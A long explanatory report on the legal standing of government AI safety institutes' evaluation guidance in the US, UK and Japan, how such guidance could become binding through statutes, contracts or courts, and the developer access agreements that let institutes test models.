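# The legal status of AI safety institutes' evaluation guidance, and how it can become binding

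## What the guidance says and what it means for it to bind

Several governments run institutes that study how to test advanced AI models. The institutes publish evaluation guidance, which recommends how to test a model and report the results, and some also test models themselves. A typical guide explains how to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how far to trust a score from a single round of tests. The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have no power to make developers follow this guidance, but others can give it legal effect. A government buyer can write a guide into a contract, a legislature can name it in a statute, and a judge can assess a company's conduct against it.

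### The three institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) restates that mandate. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre's name has since changed again, and its NIST web page is now headed *Center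 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report calls it CAISI throughout.

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023. Its support for other evaluators includes software and working advice. It maintains Inspect, a free program for running model tests, and its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions a new Engineering Playbook among the tools shown at a meeting of institutes in Seoul in July 2026.

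Japan opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The institute has kept its original name.

### NIST's guides

NIST AI 800-1 would probably cost developers more than any of the institutes' other documents if it became law. It addresses misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause serious harm, for example by developing a chemical weapon or attacking computer networks. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), opens by offering "voluntary guidelines". It then sets out seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before a model exists to disclosing how the developer manages the risk. Each objective has suggested practices, detailed recommendations, and a list of records that would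 show what the developer did.

Two of the practices concern testing. Developers should measure dangerous capabilities before deployment, and should get the best performance they can out of the model, because a low score might otherwise only reflect weak testing. They can do this by rewording prompts, adding software around the model or training it further. They should also assemble red teams, groups that attack a system's safeguards as a real adversary would, and give each team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. Another recommendation deals with theft. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential and learns that the risk of unauthorised access has risen, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the risk under control. A company can ignore this recommendation today without breaking any law, but the same words in a statute could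 require it to stop a training run.

Draft AI 800-1 lets developers meet each objective in whatever way they judge proportionate and replace the suggested practices with others. A developer that replaces a practice can record why its own method works at least as well. Corporate governance codes often use a similar principle, "comply or explain", but under those codes shareholders receive the explanation, whereas AI 800-1 gives nobody a right to it.

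The comment period on the second draft ran to 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft cites Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, as part of its basis, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, the month the draft came out.

NIST AI 800-2 covers a narrower and more routine subject, automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026. Its purpose, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is the "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices. The draft covers, in order, deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers,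 deployers and outside evaluators, but also asked for comments from procurement specialists, who might one day demand such reports from suppliers.

Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the document still appears to be a draft. On 5 December 2026, NIST's online news list showed no final version, and a guide that the institutes' international network completed in July 2026 links to the January text.

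*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews each practice in the draft. Some of the recommendations it discusses are specific enough that they could be written as rules, such as stating how uncertain a score is. The draft distinguishes two sources of variation: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 questions right. If those questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 64% to 76%, which a sales brochure quoting only "70%" would leave out.

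The draft also recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so that readers can see which questions the model failed as well as its total score. It lists releasing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. A binding requirement to release transcripts would need exceptions, because evaluators often keep benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and a full transcript reveals the questions.

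The Princeton researchers want the draft to make repeated attempts at each question a basic requirement, whereas it now treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their own study covered 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) that succeeds 70% of the time may fail the same tasks on every run, which its users can plan around, or different tasks each time, which they cannot. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases from a single run. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks, but this point follows from logic and does not depend on the choice of benchmark. It also matters legally, because a contract that adopted the January draft word for word would leave repeated attempts optional.

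On 24 November 2026, CAISI published a draft on a harder kind of test, which measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with, say, an internet search. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for superintelligence.

### The Japanese guides and the joint guide

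J-AISI published two guides in September 2024. Its guide to evaluation perspectives sets out what an evaluator should look at, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. Its guide to red teaming explains how to plan an attack on one's own system, carry it out and act on the findings. Both are advice to organisations that develop or provide AI systems, and neither creates a legal duty by itself. Their standing under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a separate question. A developer who ignored the first guide would not break a rule by doing so, although Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI guide on evaluation perspectives in Artificial Intelligence safety*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, files it under the category "testing requirement".

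The institutes also write guidance together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guide, *Best Practice*, which builds on AI 800-2 and is written for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and bodies that test other people's models. The guide covers only automated tests and leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Among other things, it recommends that evaluators check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample and record every change they make to a prompt or a scoring rule.

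In the introduction, the network describes the guide as "aimed at supporting" these evaluators, which does not command them to do anything. The body of the guide uses "should" frequently. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* uses "can" instead when it summarises the guide, saying that it explains how evaluators can define what they measure, design a repeatable process, and so on. The choice of verb has no legal consequence while the guide is only advice, but it would matter a good deal to a lawyer working out what a supplier had promised by agreeing to follow it.

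### Soft law and the trouble with "consider"

Lawyers call these texts soft law, meaning rules or recommendations that are intended to guide conduct but that no court will enforce on their own. All of them are voluntary in themselves, but a contract or statute written by someone else may make them binding.

Guidelines also differ from technical standards. NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) says that agencies produce "voluntary guidelines for private actors", while a standard is a document "established by consensus". CAISI can therefore issue a guideline when it likes, but cannot present it as something the industry has agreed on. A standard is also soft law until a law or contract incorporates it.

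The institutes wrote their guides as advice, so a contract that merely refers to one may bind the supplier to very little. If a contract requires a supplier to follow AI 800-2, the supplier could consider reporting item-level results, decide against it because of the cost, and report one total score. It would arguably still comply, because the guide only recommends that it *consider* the fuller report. AI 800-1 raises a similar problem because it expressly allows alternative practices. Anyone who wants a firm duty has to rewrite the recommendation as a requirement ("the supplier shall report item-level results") or name a person who decides whether the supplier's reasons are good enough.

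There is also a case for keeping the wording soft. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls its approaches "nascent" and warns that results from misuse tests may not carry over to real situations. If a legislature wrote these methods into law, developers could have to keep running tests that evaluators had abandoned. This is a much stronger objection to mandating the detailed recommendations on how to run a test than to requiring developers to disclose how they tested, because disclosure stays useful whatever the method.

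### Six forms of force

A recommendation can come to matter legally or practically in six ways. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, all based on the recommendation that a developer should report item-level results alongside a total score.

| Form of force | How it might apply to item-level reporting | What a developer risks by not reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct legal duty | A statute orders developers to report this way | A fine or a court order |
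| Contract term | A customer writes the requirement into a purchase contract | Loss of payment, termination, or a suit for breach |
| Condition of a benefit | An agency gives grants or a place on an approved list only to developers that report this way | Going without the benefit |
| Presumption or safe harbour | A statute demands "reliable testing" and treats developers that follow the guide as compliant, or shields them from liability | Having to prove compliance some other way, or facing claims without the shield |
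| Evidence in court | An injured person argues that a careful company would have followed the guide | Damages, if the court agrees and the failure caused the harm |
| Request that is costly to refuse | Officials ask for the reports and have contracts or permissions to give or withhold | Lost business or official goodwill, with no formal penalty |

Direct duties and contract terms often make an outside document binding by naming it, which is called incorporation by reference. The drafter can name a fixed edition, such as the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2, but the obligation then won't change as the science advances. A reference to "the current version" stays up to date, but it lets NIST change people's obligations by revising a document that it wrote as advice. Federal Register rules require US federal agencies to name a particular edition when they incorporate a publication into their regulations.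 Parties to a private contract can agree to either kind of reference.

A presumption is less strict than a duty because the developer may still test in its own way, though it must then show that its way satisfies the law. Many companies will follow the guide to avoid having to show this, so a guide backed by a presumption can shape behaviour almost as strongly as a mandatory one. When a guide serves as evidence in court, nobody enforces it in advance, and it becomes important only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

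Requests from officials are the hardest to trace or challenge, because a developer that yields to one may have no order to appeal and may leave no public record of what it agreed to.

For each way guidance can become binding, we explain below what triggers the obligation, who can enforce it, and what the penalty is for breaching it. A severe penalty has little effect if the only agency that can seek it is unwilling to.

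### Following a guide and admitting testers

Following AI 800-2 is separate from giving CAISI a model to test, though public debate tends to call both "voluntary testing". NIST lists them as separate tasks for CAISI: developing guidelines and best practices, and establishing "voluntary agreements" with developers while leading evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. A developer can follow all of AI 800-2 without giving the government access to its models, or give CAISI an unreleased model and still report its own test results however it likes.

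Evaluation guidance and government testing also produce different evidence. A developer that follows a guide keeps its own records and chooses what to publish, unless another rule requires otherwise. A government test produces findings that the developer does not write. Companies would therefore still be evaluating their own models under a law that made AI 800-2 mandatory. If a law made government testing mandatory instead, they could still advertise a score of 70% without any supporting detail.

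An institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, but not to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. CAISI has assessed two Chinese open-weight models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST has also begun a broader programme in which organisations submit models for testing on data that the developers have not seen. "Participation is voluntary", according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but participants must accept the programme's requirements.

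## Why the institutes cannot compel anyone

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Two statutory provisions cover NIST's work on AI, one general and one specific, and neither lets the agency give orders to companies.

### NIST's powers

The general provision is NIST's organic act, the statute that creates the agency and lists its functions, at section 272 of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. Congress describes NIST there as a "laboratory" and gives it functions to match: assisting industry, keeping the national standards of measurement, advising government and companies on technical problems, and cooperating with others on voluntary consensus standards. A further list of 32 activities ranges from calibrating instruments to studying fire-resistant building materials. The last item lets the director add "other activities similar to those specified", which could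 include a new kind of measurement but probably not a power to compel anyone.

The broadest phrase in the act authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, "to take all actions necessary and appropriate" for its purposes. This probably does not include regulating AI, because the functions that follow are all about helping and measuring. The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political significance.

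Section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, puts duties on NIST and its director but none on developers. The word "voluntary" appears in it six times. Congress told NIST to support "best practices and voluntary standards" for trustworthy AI, to develop a "voluntary risk management framework", and to write guidance on voluntary data sharing. It also barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products.

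Neither provision grants the powers a regulator normally has, which are to make rules, inspect, demand information, and impose or seek fines. The US road safety agency, for example, sets standards that every new car must meet, and it can order a recall or seek a penalty when a manufacturer breaks them. NIST cannot require a developer to hand over a model before release or share its internal test logs, and it cannot fine a developer for advertising a misleading score.

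Congress has given NIST stronger powers in other fields, which makes the omission look deliberate. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST can enter the site of a building collapse that killed many people and subpoena evidence. It has no similar power to subpoena records about AI models. Federal information security law also lets the Secretary of Commerce make NIST's security standards compulsory for federal agencies' computer systems.

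Both provisions do let NIST enter contracts and cooperative research arrangements, which is how CAISI gets access to closed models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed memoranda with frontier developers as its source of access to models before and after their release.

A president cannot fill the gap alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies and can put duties on private companies only if a statute (or, rarely, the Constitution itself) supports it. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how those models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on supplying the national defence, rather than from NIST's own powers. This is probably the closest that NIST's AI guidance has come to binding developers across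 the country, but AI 800-1 was still a draft and the department had only proposed its regular reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order. Trump's own Executive Order 14409, on models with strong cyber capabilities, is subject to the same limit on binding private companies.

### A centre that a secretary can rename or close

CAISI has an even weaker legal basis than NIST. Neither provision mentions it, because the Commerce Department set it up on its own authority. FedScoop reported in June 2026 that it still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". A Secretary of Commerce can therefore rename the centre, change its work or close it. If that happened, NIST would keep its statutory duties on AI, and the published guides would stay on its website until someone withdrew them.

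The two changes of name so far needed no vote in Congress, and neither did the change of mission that came with the first. In the same March presentation, NIST gave CAISI five areas of focus:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

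The list does not mention safety, which was in the centre's name a year earlier. The White House can also change the content of NIST's guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk management framework, which Congress had required by statute.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. An appropriation permits an agency to spend money for a limited time, and this one gives CAISI no power over developers.

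### The move towards the White House

CAISI's reporting line, like its name, has proved easy to change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October 2026 report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

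On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. The Commerce Department had hired one in April and fired him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

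Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work and alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But the reports agree on the main point, that people outside the Commerce Department now direct some of CAISI's work or soon will.

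CAISI has no legal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the department. Its director has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and no statute requires it to publish its findings. Any independence it had was customary and rested on NIST's reputation as a scientific agency that does not take sides. That reputation matters for the guidance too, because a judge or buyer has less reason to rely on a testing guide if they suspect that political staff edited it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. CAISI also did not stop publishing entirely, since it released its draft on uplift studies on 24 November. But that draft explains how to run a test and does not report results for a named company's model, which are what the critics expect officials to suppress.

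The informality also makes the arrangement hard to challenge. In NIST's organic act, Congress assigned the agency's functions to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NIST director. A lawyer could question White House officials' authority if they signed CAISI's agreements or approved its guides themselves, but telling CAISI's staff what they would like leaves the formal chain of command unchanged.

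### Bills that would give CAISI a statute

The most advanced attempt to put CAISI into law is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Later secretaries could not close or rename the center without an act of Congress, but they could still dismiss its director, because the text contains no protection against that.

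The bill would not let the centre compel anyone. Developers would enter "a voluntary agreement" before the centre tested their models, and NIST's guidelines would be for "voluntary adoption". The centre would have to assess whether developers were adopting the guidelines, which might embarrass those that were not, but the bill does not require it to publish the assessment. Subsection (g) rules out "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" for the director.

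Another clause would stop any federal, state, local or tribal government from using information that a developer gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. The organic act already has a similar rule for what companies tell NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure, but that rule does not cover AI testing in general. The clause is evidently meant to encourage companies to share more with the centre by keeping their secrets from regulators. But if CAISI found a dangerous flaw in a model during a voluntary test, a state regulator could not use the information the developer had supplied, and would have to get it some other way.

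The section would expire after five years. Before then, the secretary could commission a study of whether the centre needs more authority, which leaves room for a stronger version later. The drafters authorised $20 million a year. According to Roll Call, Obernolte himself called that figure "insufficient" when he proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment.

Two related proposals take the same approach. FedScoop reported that Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for a centre that writes voluntary guidelines. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), so it faces opposition that has little to do with CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026)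 places the centre under a title that begins with "Voluntary".

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress does not appear to have passed a statute for CAISI since.

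### When guidance counts as a rule

Agencies sometimes put pressure on companies through documents that they call guidance, and US courts have had to decide when such a document is really a regulation. The main statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, governs legislative rules, which are regulations that bind people outside the agency much as a statute does. To make one, an agency needs power from Congress to regulate the subject, and it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision. The act exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from the comment process, and most guidance is one or the other. An agency that skips the comment process this way cannot treat the guidance as law.

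*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) is the leading case on an agency that treated its guidance as binding while denying that it was. Under the Clean Air Act, large polluters need operating permits. State authorities issue most of them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block them. An EPA regulation required some permits to include periodic monitoring of emissions. In 1998 the agency issued guidance telling the states to review monitoring requirements much more widely and to add to them where they fell short. Power companies and trade associations sued. The EPA replied that the document was only guidance, and pointed to a closing paragraph that said so.

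The federal appeals court in Washington gave that paragraph little weight and looked at how the agency used the document. If an agency treats a text as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to believe that permits that don't follow it will be invalid, the text is binding in practice. The court decided that the EPA had in effect changed its regulation without inviting public comment, and it set the guidance aside in full.

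The same court reached the opposite result in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), another dispute over EPA guidance, this time on coal mine permits. It upheld the guidance because states and applicants remained legally free to ignore it, and it emphasized legal effect over practical pressure. The two decisions are hard to reconcile fully, and lawyers still disagree about how much pressure turns advice into a rule.

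NIST's AI guides count as nonbinding under either case. NIST issues no permits to developers and brings no enforcement actions against them, so it has no occasion to treat AI 800-2 as binding. It published drafts and invited comments, as agencies do when they make regulations, but following that procedure does not give it power that Congress has not granted. A court would probably decline to hear a developer's challenge to AI 800-2, because courts review agency action under the act only when it is final and has legal consequences.

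The doctrine could matter if an agency with regulatory power used the guide. Suppose the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether many medical devices can go on sale, told its reviewers to reject any AI device whose maker had not tested it according to AI 800-2. A manufacturer could sue and cite *Appalachian Power*. If it won, the court would strike down the instruction, and the FDA would have to impose the requirement through a proper regulation. The case therefore protects companies from guidance that an agency treats as binding without issuing a regulation. It does not help anyone who wants a court to enforce the guidance, because proving that a document binds in practice is grounds for annulling it. A challenge also requires a document, or at least an identifiable decision, and there may be neither if officials apply pressure by telephone.

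### The British institute

UK AISI is a unit of a ministry, and no Act of Parliament sets out its functions. Ministers created it using the ordinary powers any department has to hire staff and spend money voted by Parliament. At its launch, they gave it the jobs of testing advanced models, carrying out safety research and sharing information. The government said then that the institute would not be a regulator. As in Washington, ministers later needed only an announcement to rename the institute, focus it on serious risks with security implications and exclude bias and freedom of speech from its work.

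British law has no close equivalent of the Administrative Procedure Act, but the result is similar. English courts have held since the early seventeenth century that the Crown cannot create new legal duties by proclamation, and the same restriction applies to ministers today. They can publish advice on testing models, but they need an Act of Parliament, or regulations made under one, to make a developer follow it.

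Parliament has passed such an Act for online platforms. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator Ofcom demand information from a platform and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. UK AISI has neither power over model developers. According to ABC News, its budget is about eight times the $10 million of its American counterpart, CAISI, but this money pays for researchers and computing time and does not add to its legal powers.

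The EU has gone further than either country. Its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent, and a developer that refuses access can be fined.

### The promised UK bill

Before it won the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised in its manifesto to close this gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no AI bill.

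Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would come within a year. He said it would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The plan would have given the institute legal power over developers and some independence from politicians, both of which CAISI lacks.

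In February 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a wider bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright, which had become the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. He left the post in September 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but a private member's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

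No Act carrying out Kyle's plan appears to be in force as of December 2026, so any obligations developers have to UK AISI come from agreements they chose to sign.

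## Access agreements between developers and governments

An access agreement lets a government institute test a developer's model, often before release. CAISI has such agreements with five developers, and the British government has signed memoranda with three of those developers. The British memoranda are public, and each contains a clause that rules out legal force. CAISI's agreements do not appear to be public, so their legal effect is uncertain.

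### What the parties have signed

On 29 August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two sides intend to do together (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, 2024). The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

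On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). NIST did not explain how the texts had changed, but its 2024 announcement was about safety research and the 2026 one was about national security.

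By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST published the total without listing the evaluations, and it seems to include tests done both before and after release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models CAISI saw in time to influence a launch, or which developers supplied them.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, signs the main memoranda. It published *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February 2025, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July 2025 and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December 2025. Testing is a small part of all three, which also cover subjects such as public services, scientific research and infrastructure.

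| Agreement | Text public? | Access to models | Clause on legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI (August 2024, later renegotiated) | Apparently not | Major new models, before and after release | Unknown |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | Apparently not | Evaluation before and after release | Unknown |
| UK with Anthropic (February 2025) | Yes | No specific promise | "voluntary, not legally binding" |
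| UK with OpenAI (July 2025) | Yes | No specific promise | "voluntary, not legally binding" |
| UK with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Yes | "priority technical access" to frontier models | "voluntary, not legally binding" |

Only Google DeepMind has agreed in a published British document to give UK AISI access to its models. Anthropic agreed to continue a research collaboration, and OpenAI agreed to work with the government on understanding risks, work that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

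UK AISI was testing models before any of these memoranda existed. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both refer to an existing partnership with UK AISI. The working terms, such as who sends which model and when, are presumably in other documents that neither side has published. UK AISI also has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* (2025) without publishing the text. The first joint projects concern the economic effects of AI and how to monitor chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

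### Whether any of them is a contract

A contract in English law needs an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value that each side gives for the other's promise) and an intention to create legal relations. Suppose a developer offers UK AISI access to its next model three weeks before launch, provided that the institute shows it the findings before publishing them. If the institute accepts, each side's promise is consideration for the other's.

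The intention to be legally bound is harder to establish. Judges infer it from what the parties wrote and did, regardless of what they privately had in mind. In business dealings, judges presume that both sides meant to be bound unless the parties clearly stated otherwise.

In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), an English paper manufacturer and its American distributor had a long-term arrangement stating that it was not a legal agreement and that no court would have jurisdiction over it. The House of Lords refused to enforce the arrangement but held that individual orders under it were binding once the manufacturer had accepted them. Similarly, a signed schedule for testing one model in a particular fortnight might be a contract even if the access memorandum it falls under is not.

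The three British memoranda are not contracts, because each has a clause like the one in *Rose and Frank*. The clauses also state that the memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the parties could still sign a separate contract. OpenAI evidently regards its memorandum as non-binding too, since it described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects. Even without the clauses, a court would struggle to enforce a promise of "priority technical access", because the phrase might mean a month with every new model or an afternoon with one of them. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic similarly states that it "is not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026).

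CAISI's agreements are harder to classify. A contract with the US government also requires an exchange of promises, and it must be made by an official with actual authority to commit the government. In *Trauma Service Group v. United States* (1997), a federal appeals court accepted that a memorandum of agreement can be a contract if it meets the usual requirements, so a document's title does not settle the question. American law puts less weight on intention. Parties can make a contract without thinking about its legal consequences, although they can prevent one by stating that they do not mean to be bound.

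A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Agencies often choose a memorandum of understanding (MOU) when they don't want enforceable duties, so the promises of access are probably not binding. But if the texts contain no clause like the British one, a lawyer could argue that CAISI's testing and feedback are consideration for the access the developer provides. Calling the agreements "voluntary" doesn't rebut this argument, because companies enter nearly all their contracts voluntarily.

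Even a binding promise of access might be hard to enforce in court. The usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss, and an institute that can't test a model loses hardly any money. A judge could order the developer to provide access instead, but judges are reluctant to force two parties to keep working together, and the developer would probably have released the model before the hearing.

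### Secrecy, security and inventions

Access agreements can still impose real duties, mostly on the government. A developer that gives testers access to an unreleased model wants them to keep it secret, protect it from theft and respect the developer's intellectual property. The parties can put these duties in a document separate from the memorandum.

The simplest access agreement is a confidentiality agreement, a contract in which the people who receive information promise to use it only for a stated purpose. It need not oblige the developer to supply anything, so a company could sign one with UK AISI and never send a model without breaching it. If the company did send a model, the institute would have to keep the details confidential.

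US agencies can also use a cooperative research and development agreement, under section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, and its partner contributes resources of its own, which can include money. The statute settles several matters that a memorandum might leave open:

- The partner can choose an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's employees make under the agreement. The government keeps the right to use them.
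- The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information.
- The laboratory can withhold some results of the joint work from the public for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner.

Courts have enforced the secrecy terms of these agreements. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached one by disclosing a company's confidential information. NIST required members of its AI safety consortium, a group of companies and universities that supports its work, to sign such an agreement. The published members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. NIST has not announced a similar agreement that covers CAISI's testing of any developer's models.

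Some duties of secrecy apply without any agreement. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. English judges can stop the misuse of information received in confidence, or award damages for it, even if the two sides signed nothing. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind forbids the parties to process personal data between them without a data-sharing agreement. The memorandum is not binding, but British data protection law applies to both sides anyway.

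The British government would have no claim under the published memorandum if OpenAI stopped sending models to UK AISI, but OpenAI could go to court immediately if a UK AISI employee leaked the design of one of its models.

### The terms that give testing its force

A test influences a developer most when it takes place early, gives evaluators deep access to the model and could lead to the publication of embarrassing results. The public knows little about the agreements' terms on timing, access or publication.

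NIST has announced that CAISI can test models before release, but has not said how many days before. If a model fails two days before launch, the developer can realistically do little except delay the launch or go ahead, whereas ten weeks would leave time to retrain it. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 does include a period of up to 30 days, but it is separate from these agreements. It is also unclear which models the agreements cover. The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", and a developer might not regard an update, or a model that only its own staff use, as one.

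More is known about how much access developers give. They "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. If a model with its safeguards on refuses to help write an attack program, the tester learns that the refusals work but not what the model could do if somebody got around them. UK AISI gets similar versions. On 1 December 2026 its cyber team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into a simulated company network in which the testers had planted no weaknesses. The institute reported in a related post that both Astra models had succeeded.

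The word "frequently" describes what developers have done, and no published term obliges them to do it again. It is also unclear whether either institute can inspect a model's weights, training data or unedited reasoning. A developer could keep its promise of access by offering the same interface customers use.

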